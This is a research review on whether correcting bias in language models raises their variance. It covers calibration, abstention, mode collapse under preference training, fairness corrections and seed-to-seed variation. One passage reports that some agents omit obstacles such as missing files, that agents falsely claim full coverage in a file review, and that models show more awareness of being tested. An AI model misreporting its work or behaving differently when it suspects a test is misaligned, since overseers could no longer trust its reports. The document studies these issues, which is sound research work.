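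The training method can also limit the side effects. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3-4B facts about fictional authors. Standard fine-tuning lowered its TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points. Taking smaller training steps when the model's error was large reduced the drop to 2.6 points and preserved calibration better, and the model learned the new facts about as well.

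### Whether repeated reports become more scattered

To test the second premise, researchers would have to ask a model several times for its confidence in the same answer, before and after a correction. Most of these studies sampled repeatedly for other reasons. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, used their ten answers per question to build training targets, then measured how confidence varied between questions.

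One of their side experiments, which added noise to the training targets, comes closer. The noise ranged from −0.05 to 0.05, so its variance was about 0.0008. On TriviaQA, a model trained with the noise stated 81 different confidence values, while one trained without it stated only 12. Yet across the tests, calibration error was 0.04 with the noise and 0.05 without it, and AUC was 0.76 with it and 0.77 without. Even if the model reproduced all of the noise at random, its Brier score would rise by only 0.0008, which is tiny compared with the bias that the training removed.

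Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer and found that instruction tuning made the explanations more alike in wording. This doesn't show whether the stated confidence also varied less. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compares outputs produced while randomly switching off parts of the network. After fine-tuning, these outputs tended to differ more than their quality warranted. This may indicate added scatter, but users don't run models with parts switched off.

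Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each MBPP+ task and checked which ones passed. CodeLlama failed every time on about 90 of the 378 tasks, and the other models did so on roughly 45 to 57. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all, so many of their errors were stable. The researchers did not compare the spread of confidence before and after a correction.

The best evidence on the second premise is still the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, in which repeated forecasts seem to have become less scattered after training.

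### When a cautious model stops answering

A model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right can decline to answer when that chance is too low. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only if p is above c/(1 + c). If c is 3, the threshold is 75%.

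Lost resolution can then lead to over-abstention, where a model declines questions it should answer. The table applies two penalties to 100 questions, using the confidence values from the start of this section.

| Stated confidence | Questions answered when c = 3 | Score | Questions answered when c = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Flattened: always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
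| Shifted: 0.8 and 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

With the higher penalty, the flattened model never answers, so it makes no mistakes but is less useful than the overconfident model it replaced, even though their Brier scores are the same. With the lower penalty, shifting doubles the score because the model stops answering questions on which it is right only 60% of the time.

Counting only wrong answers would therefore make over-abstention look like a success. Developers can detect it by requiring an answer to every declined question and checking how many are right. Some lost right answers are unavoidable. At c = 2, the shifted model declines 50 questions. Answering them would have produced 30 right answers, but also 20 errors with a total penalty of 40 points.

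Many tests create the opposite incentive. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This sets c to 0, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. But a model that hedges on every answer is no better, because the user can't tell from its hedging which answers to check.

Simply asking a model to be cautious may not work. Rathnasuriya and Yang told code models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to say "I don't know". In their main example, OpenCoder had to write a program that checked whether a number was the difference of two squares. Instead of declining, it wrote one that checked for a sum of two squares. The other models showed the same tendency, but the researchers give only examples and don't report how often each model declined.

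### Agents that leave out obstacles

Instructions have worked better for agents that fail to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

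An average over all the alignment tests could hide this change. The instructions don't change the model itself, so they may not help when a developer uses it in another tool. The instructions may have worked because an agent that looks for a missing file can read the error message, whereas OpenCoder had no comparable evidence that its program was wrong.

If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, the measured rate of omissions will be too low. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, or evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra did, and argues that this makes the tests more misleading.

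Tests of these corrections also need tasks in which nothing goes wrong. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents falsely claimed full coverage in about 409 runs. Suppose a correction taught every agent to end its report with "I did not read all the files." The false claims of full coverage would disappear, but the new statement would be false in the roughly 366 runs that did cover everything. Because every report would include it, users could not tell which reviews to repeat.

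## Whether preference training spreads answers out or narrows them

Preference training usually makes a model's repeated answers to a prompt more uniform, whereas the hypothesis predicts more variation. For example, an agent may come to end every report with the same disclaimer. Corrections are a partial exception, because they often push a model toward an answer it rarely gives, which can raise its sampling variance.

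### Why the training objective narrows answers

The model that maximizes the training objective weights each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), as described in the section on sycophancy. This multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. At β = 1, training raises the odds of the first answer from 1.5:1 to 4.1:1, so its probability rises to 80%. At β = 0.25, the odds rise to 82:1 and the probability to 99%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Successful training with this objective therefore narrows the model's answers, at least when β is small.

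Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal model at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

The effect on total error depends on why the raters disagree. If each rater has an 80% chance of recognizing the right answer, training acts like a majority vote and removes nearly all the errors. If 80% of them share a misconception, the model becomes almost certain to repeat it. If they have different tastes, the minority's taste disappears from the outputs, although neither group's preferred answer was wrong.

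### When a correction raises variance

Suppose the two answers in the example are equally good ways to open a letter, and the extra point came from raters preferring the more familiar one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that people tend to favor answers to which pretrained models assign high probability, even among equally correct ones.

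If developers remove the unwarranted point and retrain from the starting model, the split returns to 60/40. Counting the first answer as 1 and the second as 0, the variance over repeated answers rises from 0.01 to 0.24. The faulty reward had suppressed this variety, so its return does no damage. Continuing to train the narrowed model would not restore the variety, because equal rewards preserve the ratio at the start of training, which is now 82 to 1.

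Variance can also rise when a correction targets a common error. The second model in the table corrects a user's false claim only 10% of the time. The reward is one point higher for correcting the claim than for agreeing with it.

| Training | Favored opening | Variance | Corrects the false claim | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.24 | 10% | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 23% | 0.18 |
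| β = 0.25 | 99% | 0.01 | 86% | 0.12 |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

Weak training doubles the second model's variance because it brings the two answers closer to equally likely. Stronger training then narrows the outputs around the correction. The second premise therefore holds for this model at β = 1 and β = 0.25. But the model's total error, the share of answers that agree with the false claim, falls from 90% to 77% and then to 14%.

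### How much narrower trained models are

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured narrowing with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as unpredictable as the model's actual output. The branching factor was two to five times lower in Llama models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training than in the pretrained versions. The largest drop, from about 12 to 1.2, applies only to the first few tokens of an answer.

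Preference training accounts for only part of this narrowing. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17.

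Some narrowing happens before preference training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds that models from the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo families produce less varied text than their training data contains.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

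| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, which may explain its large early drop in diversity. DPO then had little left to remove. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and stayed almost as varied as the pretrained model, but it solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

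### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A drop in diversity can mean that a model makes fewer mistakes or that it gives a narrower range of correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On the coding test HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. About 57% to 64% remained on math problems and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

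Total error fell along with variance. The researchers report that the pretrained model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems and Think solved 93%. A majority vote of 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers had so little variation left for the vote to cancel.

On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. When a model's usual answer is wrong, narrowing makes the error more consistent.

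Creative writing has no correct story, so the spread between stories is not an error. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the pretrained model's diversity on this task, yet an automated judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. The judge's preference is evidence about quality, but the definition of total error used here does not apply to creative writing.

Yang and colleagues provide a better test, using science questions from MMLU that each have one correct option. Llama-3-70B got 78.0% right before the later stages of training and 78.5% after them, while the standard deviation of its scores fell from 27.8 points to 16.4. If these standard deviations are averages over the questions, as seems likely from their size, then variance fell while total error hardly changed, so squared bias must have risen. That would be the opposite of the proposed trade-off, in which bias falls and variance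 rises.

The result depends on the sampling settings. With more random sampling, the pretrained model's accuracy dropped to 63.5% and the trained model's only to 75.9%, so the later training cut total error by about 12 points. Even with less random sampling, training raised the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 54.0% to 63.0%. Meta's training had many goals, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of correcting one bias.

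### Making preference training less narrow

The penalty for moving away from the starting model has two parts. One discourages answers that the starting model finds unlikely, and the other rewards varied output. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety its own weight, α. The ideal model then multiplies

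(starting probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward/α)

and rescales. If α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. In the letter example at β = 0.25, doubling α to 0.5 lowers the favored opening from 99% to 90%.

Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of one token at a time. This matters because a high token temperature can produce nonsense words. The researchers trained a Mistral model on human preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairs, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, although adding enough variety eventually reduced quality.

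In math, the more varied models did worse with a single attempt, so their extra variance raised total error. Ordinary DPO was also best on easy and medium problems. The extra variance helped on the hardest GSM8K problems. With 128 attempts and a checker to pick out any correct solution, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% on those problems.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options less reliable. Training with a larger α also lowered this calibration error, eventually below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed about the same.

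However, better probabilities can make randomly sampled answers less accurate. Suppose a model's preferred option on two-option questions is right 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 99%. Lowering that probability to 70% reduces the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its error rate rises from 30% to 42%. Always choosing the more probable option keeps the error rate at 30%. A developer therefore has to specify whether total error refers to the model's probabilities or its answers.

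### Matching the variety of human answers

For some tasks, the correct output is a distribution. A model asked for a random digit, for example, should give each digit 10% of the time. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found that pretrained models' choices varied greatly with the wording of such requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and preference training generally concentrated the choices further on a few favorites, such as 7, instead of spreading them evenly.

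Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's variety with a target by calculating how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. This collision probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. For a target population split 60/40, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A model split 80/20 has a ratio of 0.68/0.52 = 1.31, so it is too repetitive. A model split 50/50 has a ratio of 0.96 and is slightly too varied.

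If developers train a model many times on fresh data, the expected ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment)/target collision probability.

Variance here means the between-run variance in the model's probabilities, summed over answers. Squared bias is the sum of the squared gaps, where each gap is the average model's probability for an answer minus the target probability. Alignment is twice the sum of each gap multiplied by the target probability, and it is positive when the average model gives too much weight to answers that are already common. Only alignment can be negative, so only alignment can make models' answers too varied on average.

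For example, suppose the target is a 60/40 split, and one run gives 80/20 while another gives 40/60. Their average is 60/40, so there is no bias. But their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, while a 60/40 split has a collision probability of only 0.52. The difference of 0.08 is the between-run variance. Random error in training therefore makes models more repetitive on average, even when it favors no particular answer.

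The 40/60 run also has a collision ratio of exactly 1, although it reverses which answer is more popular. So a ratio of 1 shows that a model has the right amount of variety, but not that its answers are right. The researchers prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model), so a model that closely matches the target must also have about the right variety.

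The formula was tested on two artificial languages with known probabilities, with 100 small models trained at each of 100 dataset sizes for each language. In one language, the models started from random weights and were too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sizes. In the other, the models started out favoring common tokens. Variance and squared bias accounted for most of their excess repetition, and alignment never contributed more than 31%.

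Two further experiments used human data. In the first, four models learned to answer opinion surveys as people from particular demographic groups had. In the second, the same models learned from working Python programs people submitted to coding contests. Two programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. The table shows median collision ratios before and after fine-tuning on the full datasets.

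| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | US election studies | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |

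Fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1, making repetitive models more varied and overly varied ones less so. Training on only a little data could move a ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5 2B began with almost exactly the right variety on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 before falling back toward 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio on the surveys was within 10% of 1.

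The survey experiment also bears on total error, because the researchers measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model to match the human answers. The median share fell in all 12 combinations of model and survey, from a range of 32% to 76% before training to a range of 6% to 11% after. It also fell when the researchers compared the models only with people whose answers they had not used in training or validation, but only to between 19% and 28%. Some of that remaining difference is noise from the small number of people in each group. The programming experiment does not bear on total error, because it measured structure and did not test whether the models' programs worked.

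These results come from supervised fine-tuning on samples of the target. In preference training, more data brings a model closer to the ideal model for its rewards, whose answers may be far less varied than those of the human population.

### Narrow models that differ from one another

Training can narrow a model's answers even when every correct answer earns the same reward, as may happen in reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that training reinforces only the answers the model happens to sample. Common answers get more reinforcement and become more common, while rare ones stop appearing and cannot recover.

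*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the correct answers started out about equally likely. In each of five runs, the model settled on a single answer. Three runs ended with the same answer, and the other two each ended with a different one.

Each finished model therefore had almost no sampling variance, but the models disagreed with one another. A developer who resampled one of them would conclude that training had removed the variation, when much of it had become variation between runs. The disagreement did not reduce accuracy, because every answer was correct. If some of the competing answers had been wrong, it would have been a matter of chance which models gave them.

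## Whether repeating the same correction gives the same model

Developers usually apply a correction once, so they can't see how much the result depends on chance. A second run with a different random seed might correct the average equally well but make different mistakes. Applied to between-run variance, the second premise is that corrected models differ from one another more than uncorrected ones do. The closest precedent comes from research on fairness, where "bias" means unequal treatment of social groups.

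### Fairness corrections and conflicting predictions

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about the same person. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether fairness corrections make it worse. They used small classifiers, not language models, to predict whether US students had above-median grades, whether Brazilian students had above-median exam scores, and whether adults earned more than $50,000 a year.

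The researchers trained ten versions of each classifier, changing only the random seed, and then applied several fairness interventions. One, Reduction, retrains the classifier repeatedly with different penalties for different mistakes and mixes the results. Another, reject-option classification, leaves the classifier alone and changes its least certain decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group. The researchers measured unfairness by averaging the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between racial groups, or between the sexes for income predictions.

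On the Brazilian data, the corrections cut this measure from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But the corrected models' scores for many individuals varied much more from seed to seed. In one student task, the uncorrected models mostly agreed, but after correction the predictions were consistent for only about half of the students and close to random for 20% of them.

This looks much like the hypothesized trade-off, but some of the increase may come from the format of the models' scores. Suppose half of the uncorrected models give a student a score of 0.48 and the other half give 0.52. The standard deviation is about 0.02, even though half of the scores fall below a passing threshold of 0.5 and half fall above it. If the corrected models output the same decisions as 0 or 1, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5. Reject-option classification outputs 0 or 1, and most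 of Reduction's scores are close to one or the other.

Rounding like this would also make scores more consistent for people far from the threshold and less consistent for people near it, a pattern Long and colleagues found in the Brazilian data. They found about as much variation under a loose fairness constraint as under a strict one, which the form of the scores explains more easily than the constraint does. Comparing final decisions before and after correction would settle the question, but the main comparisons use scores.

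### Why a group average leaves individual decisions open

A fairness constraint can create real disagreement too. Suppose 20 qualified people apply for a job, ten from group A and ten from group B. Every uncorrected model accepts the same eight from A and the same six from B. To close the gap, each corrected model rejects one more person from A and accepts one more from B. There are 8 × 4 = 32 ways to do this, all equally accurate, and each training run picks one at random.

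| Measurement | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from group A | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Accepted from group B | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average signed error | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Squared bias, averaged over people | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Between-run variance | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gap between the groups disappears and total error stays the same. Squared bias, calculated person by person, falls by as much as variance rises, because the errors no longer always fall on the same people. But the average signed error doesn't change, since each model still accepts 14 of the 20 people. Removing a gap between groups therefore need not reduce the average signed error, which limits what fairness research can show about corrections for sycophancy or overclaiming.

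The variance in the example is also avoidable. A fixed rule could reject the lowest-scoring person accepted from A and accept the highest-scoring person rejected from B. If the scores were stable, every run would then produce the same decisions.

Long and colleagues give an example in which a fairness constraint creates a tie. Without the constraint, a single threshold minimizes errors, but its fairness gap is 0.15. Requiring a gap of at most 0.1 rules out that threshold and leaves two equally accurate ones, one on either side of it. The developer's choice between them is arbitrary, but it changes the outcome for everyone whose score falls between the two.

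They also prove that, in the worst case, ten models that are each 90% accurate for every group could give conflicting predictions about every person. Even one dissenting model in ten counts as a conflict, though, and any two of these models would disagree about only 20% of people.

### Later evidence from fairness research

Newer work suggests that a trade-off is possible but not inevitable. The survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase multiplicity and an argument that they need not. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which accounting for the variance between retrained models removed much of the apparent benefit of common fairness interventions.

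Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether released people will return. Using data on about 17,500 releases, they searched for simple scoring models that were accurate and had small gaps in error rates between groups. Many models met both conditions, but they agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

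The correction method can add its own randomness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a tool whose corrected outputs changed between identical runs, even though the researchers had fixed the seeds of the underlying classifiers. The tool chooses between thresholds partly at random, using a separate seed that they had not set.

In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), researchers repeated a correction with 20 seeds on 42,138 predictions. The correction for residency changed 706 predictions every time, and the one for age changed 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The method fits a logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution, so different seeds produce nearly the same model. Large neural networks have many good solutions, so different seeds may produce different models.

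Even a single trained model can give different decisions if the computer's arithmetic changes. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a fixed language model on 204,204 records with slightly less precise arithmetic. This changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another, and the two groups of affected people only partly overlapped. No audit verdict changed in the main tests.

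A much coarser number format had a larger effect on a second model. The model selected 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042, below the audit's limit of 0.05. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the coarser one failed the audit too. An apparent reduction in bias can therefore come from a change in how many people a model selects.

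### How much retrained models differ

Studies of fine-tuning show that the effect of the random seed ranges from negligible to very large. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ganesh (2023) trained 65 image classifiers with different seeds and settings. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. These last two percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the difference between them may be only five pictures.

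Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found similar variation with larger groups in a speech model. They fine-tuned it with six seeds and measured its word error rate, which is transcription errors divided by words spoken. For Black speakers, the rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs. The usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

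On recordings like those used in training, the six models' error rates differed by 0.04 points, but on another collection they differed by 8.57. The seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second, so a developer who chose by ordinary validation score would have picked the worst model for the second set. The researchers calculate that the ethnicity gap, relative to the overall error rate, would have to differ by more than 0.30 between two single runs to stand out from seed variation.

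In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on ordinary instructions and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests they fulfilled. A Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% or 82%, depending on the random seed. The models also chose their words partly at random. By our calculation, that alone would typically produce a range of at most about 5 points across five runs, so some of the difference probably comes from training. This was the largest difference among many cases, so it overstates the typical spread.

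Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three training runs, described in the first section, taught a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The runs' scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change they tested in the data or training recipe. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 3% and 10% in the others, so part of the drop may reflect formatting instead of reasoning. Other behavior was stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

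Three runs give a very rough estimate of variance. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4, reliably detecting a 6.3-point improvement would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point improvement would take about 40.

Some studies found less variation. In the five runs for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the share of programs written in one of two coding styles ranged from 82% to 86%. With only 200 to 245 programs per run, test noise alone could produce a range that large, so the experiment found no clear difference between the runs. However, any two sets of training documents overlapped by more than 80%, and less similar sets might have produced more variation.

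Two runs can also have the same overall score but differ on particular questions. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs each of two preference-training methods. With one method, both runs scored 57.2% overall, but 57% and 55% on questions about four events. With the other, the runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35% and 41.5% on four-event questions. In the third section's terms, the overall score measures level noise and can miss pattern noise.

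### Repeated runs with and without the extra training

Most of these studies had no control group, so they show how much the results of one kind of fine-tuning vary, but not whether a correction adds variance.

The most relevant comparison in language models comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They trained three models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, using 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers. They then measured how often each model sided with the Democratic majority, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the typical standard deviation across three seeds for five sequences of training methods.

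| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave less variable results than supervised fine-tuning alone for all three models. Reinforcement learning with GRPO increased the variation for two models and reduced it for the third. Preference training therefore has no single effect on variance between runs. DPO's results may vary less because it tends to exaggerate whichever opinion is more common in the training data, which pushes scores toward 0 or 1, where they have less room to vary.

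These runs created political leanings. Liu and colleagues studied removing them in a separate experiment, in which they gave models a preference and then trained them again on different mixtures of data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought the score to 0.5 when the new data was roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data left most of the original preference in place, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers. The seed tests did not cover this experiment, so we can't tell whether removing a preference made the models more variable.

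A score of 0.5 also does not determine the individual answers, as in the hiring example. Two runs could produce models whose answers each match the Democratic position on half of the questions, but on opposite halves. A developer would see the same balanced score both times, although the two models' answers would differ on every question.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of two training recipes. Three runs of plain fine-tuning answered between 52.0% and 52.2% of general-knowledge questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Four runs of a modified recipe scored between 66.5% and 69.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The ranking of answers by confidence varied about equally under both recipes. Accuracy varied more between the modified runs, but even the worst of them made far fewer errors than the best plain run, so the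 second premise holds here and the third fails. However, the modified recipe was not a correction for a known bias, and most of the extra variation comes from one unusually good run.

### Combining several runs

Averaging the scores of independently trained models reduces variance. Long and colleagues averaged corrected models in groups of up to 30. Variation for the most affected people fell to the level of single uncorrected models once they averaged 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US student data. The averaged models kept their small fairness gaps.

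Averaging scores doesn't always make decisions stable. If a person's long-run average score is almost exactly at the threshold, two groups of 30 models could still produce opposite decisions.

Combining decisions can also undo a correction. In the hiring example, seven out of eight corrected models accept each of the eight people from group A, so a majority vote accepts them all. Only one in four accepts each of the four people from group B whom the original model rejected, so the vote rejects them all. The vote therefore accepts eight people from A and six from B, the same as before the correction. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee that averaging preserves fairness, so a developer has to test the combined model as well as its parts.

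Combining models takes a manageable amount of compute for small classifiers but not for large language models. Combining 30 language models requires 30 training runs, and then 30 answers to each question.

Merging the trained parameters into one model avoids having to run many models, but it doesn't necessarily remove seed variation. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), researchers merged sets of parameter changes learned from different preference data. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the merged models' scores on a search task still varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points. But the difference between two merging methods had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, because the researchers applied both methods to the same trained components. Developers can test any correction applied after training in the same way, by comparing corrected and uncorrected versions of the same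 trained model so that the variation they share cancels.

Singh and Castillo prefer not to average the models, because a combined model is harder to explain to prison staff and the people it assesses. They instead give each person the lowest risk that any acceptable model assigns. This resolves disagreements in the person's favor, but it can bring back bias. If five models' estimates are unbiased and vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of the five is about 6 points too low on average. This bias is smaller when the models' estimates are closer together.
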